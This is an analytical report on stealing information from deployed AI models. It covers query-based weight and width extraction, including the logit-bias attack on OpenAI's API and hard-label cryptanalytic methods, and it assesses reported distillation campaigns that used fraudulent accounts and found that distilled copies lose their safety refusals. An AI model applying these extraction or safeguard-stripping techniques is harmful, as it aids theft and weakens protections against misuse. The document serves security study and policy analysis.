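Suppose a spam filter labels 90 of 100 test emails correctly. A copy that gives the same label as the filter every time, including on the ten mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Another copy that labels all 100 emails correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. A company that needs a spam filter would prefer the accurate copy, while a spammer would prefer the faithful one because it shows which spam the real filter will let through. Even the faithful copy may not be functionally equivalent to the filter, since it could label an email unlike any of the 100 differently.

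None of these goals requires the copy to have the target's own weights, which answers alone can't reveal. In many networks, someone could double all the weights leading into one unit, halve the weights leading out of it, and get exactly the same answers. Questioning can therefore produce, at most, one of the many sets of weights that behave identically.

Even that can take an impractical number of questions. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks whose output is zero for nearly every input. Finding the other inputs may take an attacker about p^k questions, where p is the number of values each input can take and the network is 3k units wide. With 256 values and k = 10, a network only 30 units wide could require about 10²⁴ questions. Real networks are rarely this hard to extract, but an attacker using any practical method has to assume that the target is not one of the exceptions.

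### Three answers and three equations

The simplest case is a *logistic model*, which adds up its inputs with different weights and converts the total into a probability. Imagine a lender that uses one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has two inputs, x₁ for income and x₂ for debt, and calculates

t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and then p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The rival doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant b (the *bias*). But it can undo the second step, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = t. Each probability therefore gives it a linear equation.

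| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.689974 | 0.8 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 0.8 |
| (2, 1) | 0.880797 | 2.0 | 2w₁ + w₂ + b = 2.0 |
| (1, 2) | 0.524979 | 0.1 | w₁ + 2w₂ + b = 0.1 |

Subtracting the top equation from the middle one gives w₁ = 1.2, and subtracting it from the bottom one gives w₂ = −0.7. That leaves b = 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.3. The rival has a functionally equivalent copy after three questions, even if the lender trained the model on a million loans.

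If the model takes d inputs, the rival needs d + 1 suitably varied questions. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on models they had trained themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. They needed 41 questions on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time. They also copied a model on Amazon's service in 70 seconds with 650 questions.

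A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy because its equations have no direct solution, so Tramèr and colleagues had to search for weights that fitted the answers. With 11,125 questions, or five per unknown, their copy gave the same label as the target on 99.96% of test inputs.

Less detailed answers make the model harder to copy, but rounding alone doesn't protect it much. If the lender rounded its probabilities to whole percentages, the rival would calculate w₁ ≈ 1.19, w₂ ≈ −0.72 and b ≈ 0.33, which is still a good copy. If the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", the rival would get "approve" all three times and have no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several kinds of model from labels alone, but needed up to 100 times as many questions.

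### Deeper networks

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, explain that for deep networks the equations become hard even to write down. Cryptographers have found another approach for networks built from *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. If you vary one input to the network and plot its output, you get straight lines with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. The positions of a unit's bends reveal the weights leading into it. An attacker can recover the first layer this way, account for its effect, and then recover the next.

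According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the method has improved quickly since 2020. Early versions needed the network's exact numerical outputs, and the time to work out whether each weight was positive or negative grew exponentially. By 2025, a method existed that used only labels and, in theory, ran in a reasonable time, but one step involved comparing huge numbers of points. Chen and colleagues cut that step from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute for a sample of 2,000 points.

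The targeted networks are still tiny. For a network with 64 units in each layer, recovering the first layer took about 21 million questions and the second took 1.8 billion. For the third, 4.9 billion questions recovered only 26 of the 64 units. Asking that many questions at 1,000 a second would take nearly two months.

A network's depth may be a more basic obstacle than the cost of the attack. The attack can't continue without finding the units' bends, the points where they switch between off and on, but some units are almost always on, so their bends rarely appear. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that finding such a bend becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, and offers a partial workaround. The efficient attacks also typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, as *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out, whereas commercial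 models often use 16 bits or fewer.

### The last layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started from a language model's last layer. This layer takes a list of h numbers, calculated from the prompt, and turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The number h is the model's *hidden width*, which is usually a few thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. If g is the list and W is the grid of weights in the last layer, the scores are z = Wg.

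The scores therefore can't vary freely. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of two, the third token's score might always be the first token's plus twice the second's. Three prompts might then produce the scores (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 7). The third list is three times the first plus twice the second, and every further prompt will also give some mixture of those two. The smallest number of lists that can be mixed to produce all the others is the *rank*, which here equals the hidden width.

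For a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists of scores and makes them the columns of a grid, Q. Since Q = WH, where each column of H holds the hidden numbers for one prompt, the rank of Q can't exceed h, and with varied prompts it almost always equals h. Rounding errors obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues calculated Q's *singular values*, which measure how strongly the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. On an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

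The same calculation recovers the last layer, W, only as the product WG, where G is an unknown h-by-h grid of numbers. More questions won't separate W from G, because a model with last layer WG and hidden numbers G⁻¹g would produce the same scores as the original, (WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg. At a hidden width of 2,048, G contains about 4.2 million unknown numbers.

OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called *logit bias*. Carlini and colleagues used a large bonus to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the same reference token each time. Comparing each token with the reference and subtracting the bonus gave four scores per question. A full list of 100,000 scores would take 25,000 questions, though finding the width doesn't require scores for the whole vocabulary.

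OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the widths were correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

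This attack was the first to extract precise information about the inside of a deployed commercial language model, but it left most of each model hidden. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract anything beyond that layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer itself.

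OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models. That same month, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who had found the same weakness, published an estimate for a gpt-3.5-turbo model in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They saw the singular values drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty answers would have inflated the measurement. The powers-of-two argument is weak, since OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. They also noted that most models of width 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, but that this one could have many more if it used only some of them for each token.

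### How providers changed their interfaces

OpenAI and Google both altered their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The attack cost about a tenth as much for a customer who could use logit bias and see log-probabilities in the same request, so an obvious remedy was to stop customers from combining them. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly removed an option that returned log-probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt.

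These changes made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reported that OpenAI's API still offered logit bias and the log-probability of the single most likely token. A customer could raise one token's bonus until that token became the most likely, and the size of the bonus would show how far behind it had been. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the number of questions this takes to deter attackers. They added that once someone has mapped a model's possible scores, others can reuse the map and get each new list of scores with far fewer questions.

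Removing logit bias would have stopped both teams, but customers use it to block unwanted words and to keep answers in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting customers ban tokens but not otherwise adjust their likelihood. They also showed that a developer can disguise a model's width by adding dummy dimensions to the last layer, and made a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

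By 2026 many providers had gone further. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) describes the typical API as returning text without any probabilities. Theorists have continued to work on rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning a whole model whose scores follow a simple enough pattern, but the algorithm needs an API that returns those scores.

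### Whole blocks in the laboratory

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why methods for recovering whole networks wouldn't work on commercial language models. These models take in words rather than arbitrary numbers, and their units are often not ReLUs. They contain extra components, such as attention, which relates words to one another. They are also far bigger than any network anyone had extracted, and their answers have limited precision.

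Researchers have since overcome some of these obstacles, though only under artificial conditions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives methods for recovering attention weights in a simplified setting and describes the work as having no immediate implications. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, and in December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) reported recovering one complete block in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. The block had about a million weights and included attention and a modern alternative to ReLU. They needed fewer than half a million questions because each answer was a list of 256 numbers. When the block ran in a 16-bit format common in AI, the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's.

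To do this, Zheng and colleagues had to know the block's design and dimensions, feed it any numbers they liked, and read its raw output. A paying customer can do none of these things, because they type words, which pass through dozens of blocks, and get words back. The block was also synthetic, and a model with a trillion weights is a million times larger. Zheng and colleagues mention another attack, from November, that recovers several layers at once, but it works on small synthetic models and needs even more detailed outputs.

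Of the five obstacles, the two that still protect commercial models best are their size and the fact that customers can exchange only words with them. An API that accepted lists of numbers instead of words, or returned the model's internal numbers, would remove part of that protection. A developer controls what its API accepts and returns, but it shouldn't assume that the mathematics of extraction will stay this far behind.

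### What outsiders can infer from text

Outsiders can estimate a model's size from what it has memorised, because a larger model can store more. Nikolić used 123,000 prompts per model to test how well models predicted the next word in 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. On 19 open models that use all their weights for every token, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

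Many leading models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token. For these models, Nikolić could establish only a minimum size. The minimum was correct for all 16 open models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its answers to 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it must have stored them to answer correctly. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models and found that the true size should usually be within about a factor of three of the estimate.

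The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 show how rough these methods are. Nikolić estimates that it has at least 111 billion weights, while Li estimates 2.2 trillion, with a range from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. The figures are compatible, but a rival couldn't learn much from them about what the model costs to run.

Training a model to be cautious can also distort estimates of its size. Li's estimates for four successive versions of Claude Opus were about 892 billion, 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion weights. Li thinks the later estimates were lower because those versions declined to answer more often, not because the models shrank.

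Mistakes can reveal how two models are related. If both give many of the same wrong answers about obscure facts, such as a year for a little-known museum, one probably derives from the other or they share a source. Li used this test to conclude that OpenAI substantially retrained each new version in its GPT-5 series. A competitor would find that useful because it suggests how much work goes into each release.

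Finer details of the architecture are harder to get. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks in which an attacker trains many networks of known design, records their answers to a fixed set of questions, and trains another model to predict a network's design from its answers. This is practical for small image classifiers. For language models, even 100 training runs on the scale of Olmo 3 would cost about $275 million, and the target's design might still differ from all 100.

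Questioning a model can also expose its training data, most clearly when the model is small. Tramèr and colleagues used about 41,000 questions to make an approximate copy of a model that recognised 40 people's faces. They then used the copy offline to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 people. Without a copy, this would have taken about 800,000 questions.

A language model's ordinary answers also reveal what was in its training data. Li asked successive models about a hacking contest at a Chinese university, and in February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenge titles from 2023, so its training data must have covered the contest. But a rival can't learn from this how the developer selected and cleaned the text, which is the information developers keep private.

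### What someone inside could add

A model's answers depend on its weights but not on how the developer arrived at them. Two teams could use different learning rates, abandon different experiments, and still end up with models that behave the same way. Even a rival that built a functionally equivalent copy couldn't tell from the answers which team's method had produced the original, so querying a model is a poor way to steal its training method.

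A rival that also has the weights, for example from a stolen file, can sometimes work out training settings that the API doesn't reveal. Many small models are trained to balance low error against small weights, and a setting called λ controls the balance. When training finishes, the slope of the error plus λ times the slope of the penalty on large weights equals zero. If those slopes are −0.6 and 3, λ must be 0.2. Zhao and colleagues note that this works only for someone who knows the model's architecture and weights. The attacker also has to calculate the error, which generally requires the training data.

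Inside knowledge could also make questioning a model more effective. An insider could state in one sentence the block dimensions that Zheng and colleagues' attack requires. But the attack also needs direct access to the block, and anyone with such access to a developer's servers could probably copy the weights. Owners of devices that run a protected model locally are the most likely to have this access without having the weights. Zhao, in a survey of attacks on language models, likewise considers recovering weights a particular concern for phones and other local devices.

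Partial access to the servers can also help. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which an attacker who shared a machine with a language model could work out the sizes of all its hidden layers. Querying commercial models had revealed only one width, so an attacker who compromised a cloud provider might learn considerably more about a model's architecture than they could through the API, even without copying any files.

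Questioning a model may be most useful to a rival for checking what its sources say. Someone selling secrets has reason to exaggerate, and the buyer can't easily verify the claims elsewhere. If the source claims that the latest release is an entirely new model, the buyer can check whether it makes the same mistakes as the previous version. If the source says the model has 200 billion weights, but it answers factual questions as well as open models ten times larger, the claim is probably false. A test like Li's takes only 1,400 questions, which look much like ordinary trivia.

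A rival that just wants a model with similar abilities can skip all this and distil the target instead.

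## Distillation campaigns against deployed models

Distillation lets a rival train its own model on the target model's answers without working out anything about the target's weights. Since early 2025, American developers and officials have accused eight Chinese companies of doing this covertly and on a large scale. The evidence that these companies queried American models is fairly strong, but how much they gained is much harder to establish.

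### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest method, the student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, just as it learned to predict web pages in pretraining. If x is a prompt and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's loss is

L(θ) = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here θ stands for the student's weights, and each p is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss. A token the student assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it assigned 80% adds 0.22.

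In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gave "large" 60% and "big" 35%, and wrote "large". A student trained on the probabilities learns that "big" was also a likely choice, which the text alone doesn't show. Commercial APIs don't return enough information for this technique, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so customers train on the text alone.

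The most valuable text is the teacher's reasoning, because it shows the student every step towards an answer. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, thinks that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Leading developers therefore hide the full reasoning or replace it with a summary. But in *The Distillation Game* (2026), students trained on commercial models' summaries still gained "nontrivial capability".

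A teacher can also act as a *grader* in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem several times and learns from the scores. A program can check arithmetic but can't easily judge legal advice, so for tasks like that the distiller gives the teacher a marking scheme and asks it to score each attempt. If four attempts score 9, 5, 5 and 1, training makes responses like the first more likely and responses like the last less likely. The student picks up the teacher's judgement without copying its wording.

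Some distillers want tasks from the deployed model more than answers. Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of different problems, each with a way to check the result. Lambert says finding good prompts is now often the hardest part. A strong model can write the problem, a solution and the tests.

Distillation saves a rival some research because the teacher's answers reflect decisions that its developer reached by experiment, such as how long to reason and when to test code. The student can acquire these habits even if nobody at the rival knows how the developer produced them. The answers also help reinforcement learning get started. A model that solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts gets almost no reward to learn from. If imitating the teacher raises that rate to one in 20, a batch of 100 attempts will contain about five successes.

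The alternative is to pay human experts to write out their reasoning. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, says that American developers do this through firms like Mercor and that using a model instead is "vastly cheaper".

### The disclosures

The accusations began soon after DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, in January 2025. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, spoke that month of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining reasoning that OpenAI's models were supposed to hide.

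Three American developers published accounts of distillation campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI reported that Chinese actors were trying to recreate its whole training pipeline, according to Wildeford and Bearman. Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic gave the most detailed account, reporting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, of which most came from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and only about 150,000 from DeepSeek.

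MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model completes a programming task over many steps. Moonshot also sought help with data analysis, computer vision and models that operate a computer. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and had it write politically safe answers to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders.

In a letter dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. They had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a Reuters report that Euronext carried. Anthropic followed this in September with a report on seven companies.

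| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning and had Claude clean and grade it |
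| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reseller of American models through a shell company |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added. They are compatible if the campaign grew. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day, and Anthropic reports a daily peak of nearly 3 million.

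Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies generally reached it through resellers, many of which used false identities and stolen payment details. Several of the companies also tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, apparently without the customers' knowledge. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Some of the forwarded material was sensitive, including surveillance footage and working passwords for a Russian government database.

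On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory. It names five of the seven companies Anthropic had named, leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, and adds StepFun. The agencies say that these six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state organised any of it.

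### The replies

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). Alibaba didn't reply to Reuters in June, or to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, said in the Global Times article that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the allegations were meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). None of the six companies named in the US intelligence advisory answered questions about it, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed it as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

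Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, to make its new Kimi K3. The most direct reply came in July from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public only on 1 July (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

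China's Ministry of Commerce gave the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the American claims lacked "any actual evidence" and did not account for the short time between the two releases. It added that many American companies distil Chinese models.

At least one does. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the post-training of its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Kimi K2.5 is an open model and Thinking Machines had a legal way to use it, so this is a poor parallel to fraudulent accounts. It does support the ministry's point that training on a competitor's answers is ordinary practice. (Whether the unauthorised kind amounts to theft is a separate legal question.)

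### How good is the attribution?

Anthropic says that it identified the three companies named in its February disclosure from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. Such evidence would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of its account on trust, even though it competes with these companies and argues that their campaigns strengthen the case for export controls.

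Shared resellers complicate the counts. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking an account to one company doesn't show that the company sent all of its traffic. Anthropic may be able to separate each company's requests, but it doesn't explain how.

Identifying who queried a model also doesn't show what they did with its answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the reasoning it collected to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but offers no public evidence of this. The student models' outputs provide some evidence. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. But a model could also learn to do this from the many AI conversations posted on the web, so the behavior doesn't distinguish a distillation campaign from careless data cleaning.

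The advisory provides less independent confirmation than its three signatories might suggest. It repeats at least one finding Anthropic had already published, that MiniMax quickly switched to a new Claude model. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they don't say which claims rest on it.

### Teachers released after their students

Some of the agencies' claims can be checked against release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

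| Public release of the teacher | Teachers on the list | What they could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | The original V3 and R1 |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Later versions only |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Versions from the second half of 2025 |

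The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product names. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, so "Mini" could be an early teacher, but it didn't release a "nano" model until April 2025.

DeepSeek therefore could not have used at least eight of the 12 to train the R1 that made it famous. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, also falls outside the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those updates. In that case, DeepSeek could have used most of the models on the list, but the list would not explain how it got its original result.

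The list leaves only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini for that. None of these models reasons at length before answering, which was R1's distinctive ability. The obvious teacher would have been o1, the reasoning model OpenAI previewed in September 2024, but it isn't on the list. DeepSeek may still have distilled o1, as OpenAI's accusation implies, but the advisory doesn't support that claim.

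The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios presented no evidence when he made the same accusation in July, according to Chow (2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July (Fortune, 2026), 15 days after the date Xian gave for Fable's public release. That is enough time to collect some answers and train on them, but hardly enough to build a 2.8-trillion-weight model around them. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Xian's joke is weaker if Moonshot had earlier access to Fable, and it doesn't address the charge that Moonshot distilled older Claude models.

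Anthropic's own report is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim. According to the report, the campaigns Anthropic attributed targeted Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models. The only distillation case it mentions involving Fable is Zhipu's abandoned attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller without Anthropic knowing, but without evidence of that, the claim about Opus is much better supported.

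Moonshot's list of teachers also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. Training on its answers needs no fraudulent account.

### Core or supplement?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' AI development. This inference holds only if the companies collected enough material to matter, the material improved their models a lot, and they lacked a good substitute. If it does hold, their progress should also follow their access to American models.

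Lambert estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns disclosed in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to matter for post-training, where the Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, at least a quarter of the amount of text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

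The assumption may be far too high. The agencies speak of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange, or about 150 billion for Alibaba. Many of the tokens will also be the distiller's own prompts, since a program working on a long task resends the conversation so far with every request. Many exchanges also produced no examples to imitate. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

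In February, Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. At the rate Anthropic reported for July, DeepSeek sent that many about every four hours. The volumes are now large enough to support the agencies' argument for at least Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

There is less evidence about what the student models gain. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the companies harvested, but it gives no figures. The experiments with summarised reasoning also suggest that student models improve.

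Distillation can easily go wrong. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on safety examples from a DeepSeek model of similar size, and the Qwen model's reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a teacher's answers make a student worse. The strongest teacher is often not the best one, and the teams behind Olmo 3 and the open dataset OpenThoughts struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers. A company with a billion tokens of Claude's reasoning would still have to work out how to train on them effectively.

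Lambert thinks the gain is largest when a laboratory enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as advanced physics problems. A long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning follows. Lambert's view fits the targets in Anthropic's reports, which included agentic coding, where Claude was unusually strong.

Beren argues that most of the improvement in current models comes from reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and that another model's answers serve mainly as a starting point. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that even this starting point is optional by training one version with reinforcement learning alone, directly from a pretrained model. That version could reason, though it was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

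This is good evidence that a laboratory can develop reasoning without collecting it from a teacher model, but it doesn't prove that the model hadn't benefited from American ones, because any model pretrained on recent web text has already learned from some AI-written answers. Beren raises the same doubt about a Microsoft model that supposedly learned to reason from scratch. Beren's company also distils other models, so Beren has a stake in the question.

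The argument also doesn't account for some of what the companies wanted from Claude. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks and tests and judge answers, and that Alibaba used it to help develop environments for reinforcement learning. Beren calls these parts the real bottleneck and says laboratories must build them for themselves. Lambert doubts that a teacher's grading helps much, because grading by a model is messy and a leading model is too expensive to use for a whole training run. That objection doesn't apply to writing the tasks, which a company pays for only once.

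Alibaba also used Claude for research on model design. If "core" covers every use of an American model to speed up AI research, the agencies have a better case, but they are no longer talking about distillation.

As Beren suggests, Chinese companies could hire their own experts to replace the teacher model, though at a higher price. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

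In October 2026, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. SCSP estimated from a chart that the American lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

The lead was smallest when R1 came out, before most of the teacher models on the agencies' list existed. It then grew during 2025, while the campaigns were supposedly under way. This is weak evidence against the agencies' claims, though American developers may have been improving faster than anyone could copy their models. SCSP itself cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

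Kimi K3's success is also ambiguous evidence about distillation, because a student model can surpass its teacher. K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, and Arena's chief executive said this challenged the idea that Chinese models advance just by learning from American ones, according to The Information. Lambert, however, recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

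Zvi's *On Kimi K3* calls the model "somewhat distilled" and puts it four to six months behind the best closed models, with its pretraining further behind than its post-training. That difference may be the most suggestive clue that K3 was distilled, because developers mostly use a teacher model's answers after pretraining. But a skilled laboratory that is short of chips would be likely to show the same pattern.

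A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the teacher's answers, but no accused company has published one. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the companies, concede that the size of the benefit is "unclear and disputed". On the public evidence, distillation seems to be a supplement that matters much more to some companies than to others. It may have been a major part of Alibaba's recent post-training, but the evidence that it produced DeepSeek's original R1 is weak. The agencies infer the benefit from the scale of the campaigns, which mostly shows how much the companies wanted the data.

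### Do copies lose their safeguards?

Anthropic said in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to make weapons or attack computers. In September it said more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer".

A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and a distiller who wants useful answers will probably discard the refusals. Some of Claude's protection also comes from separate programs that screen requests, and training on Claude's answers can't reproduce those programs.

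Training on harmless material can weaken a student's existing safeguards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on ordinary tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The experiments trained only a small add-on to each student's weights and relied on automated judges, so the effect in a full-scale training run could be larger or smaller.

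In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a copy of a medical model on its answers and tested it with 50 harmful medical prompts. The copy gave unsafe answers to 43, compared with 23 before this training and 33 for the medical model itself. Distillation made the copy less safe, but the medical model failed two-thirds of the test, so it had few safeguards to pass on. The result is therefore little evidence of how safe a copy of a well-protected model would be.

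Distillation can also transfer dangerous abilities despite the teacher's safeguards. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that training an open model on a protected teacher's answers to harmless questions closed about 39% of the measured gap in a harmful capability.

But distillers can transfer safety if they want to. In *ThinkSafe*, a small DeepSeek model trained on safety examples from a Qwen model improved by 14.3 percentage points on a combined safety measure. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that student models trained on a teacher's reasoning about safety became safer to varying degrees, and that larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students.

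A copy doesn't automatically inherit the original model's safeguards, but a distiller can choose which kinds of caution to copy, as DeepSeek's requests for politically safe answers show. It can also add its own safety training afterwards, so testing a particular copy is the only way to know how safe it is. If the distiller then publishes the weights, as Moonshot does with Kimi, anyone who downloads them can train the model further and weaken any safeguards it has.

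## Protecting the development process: security levels and compartments

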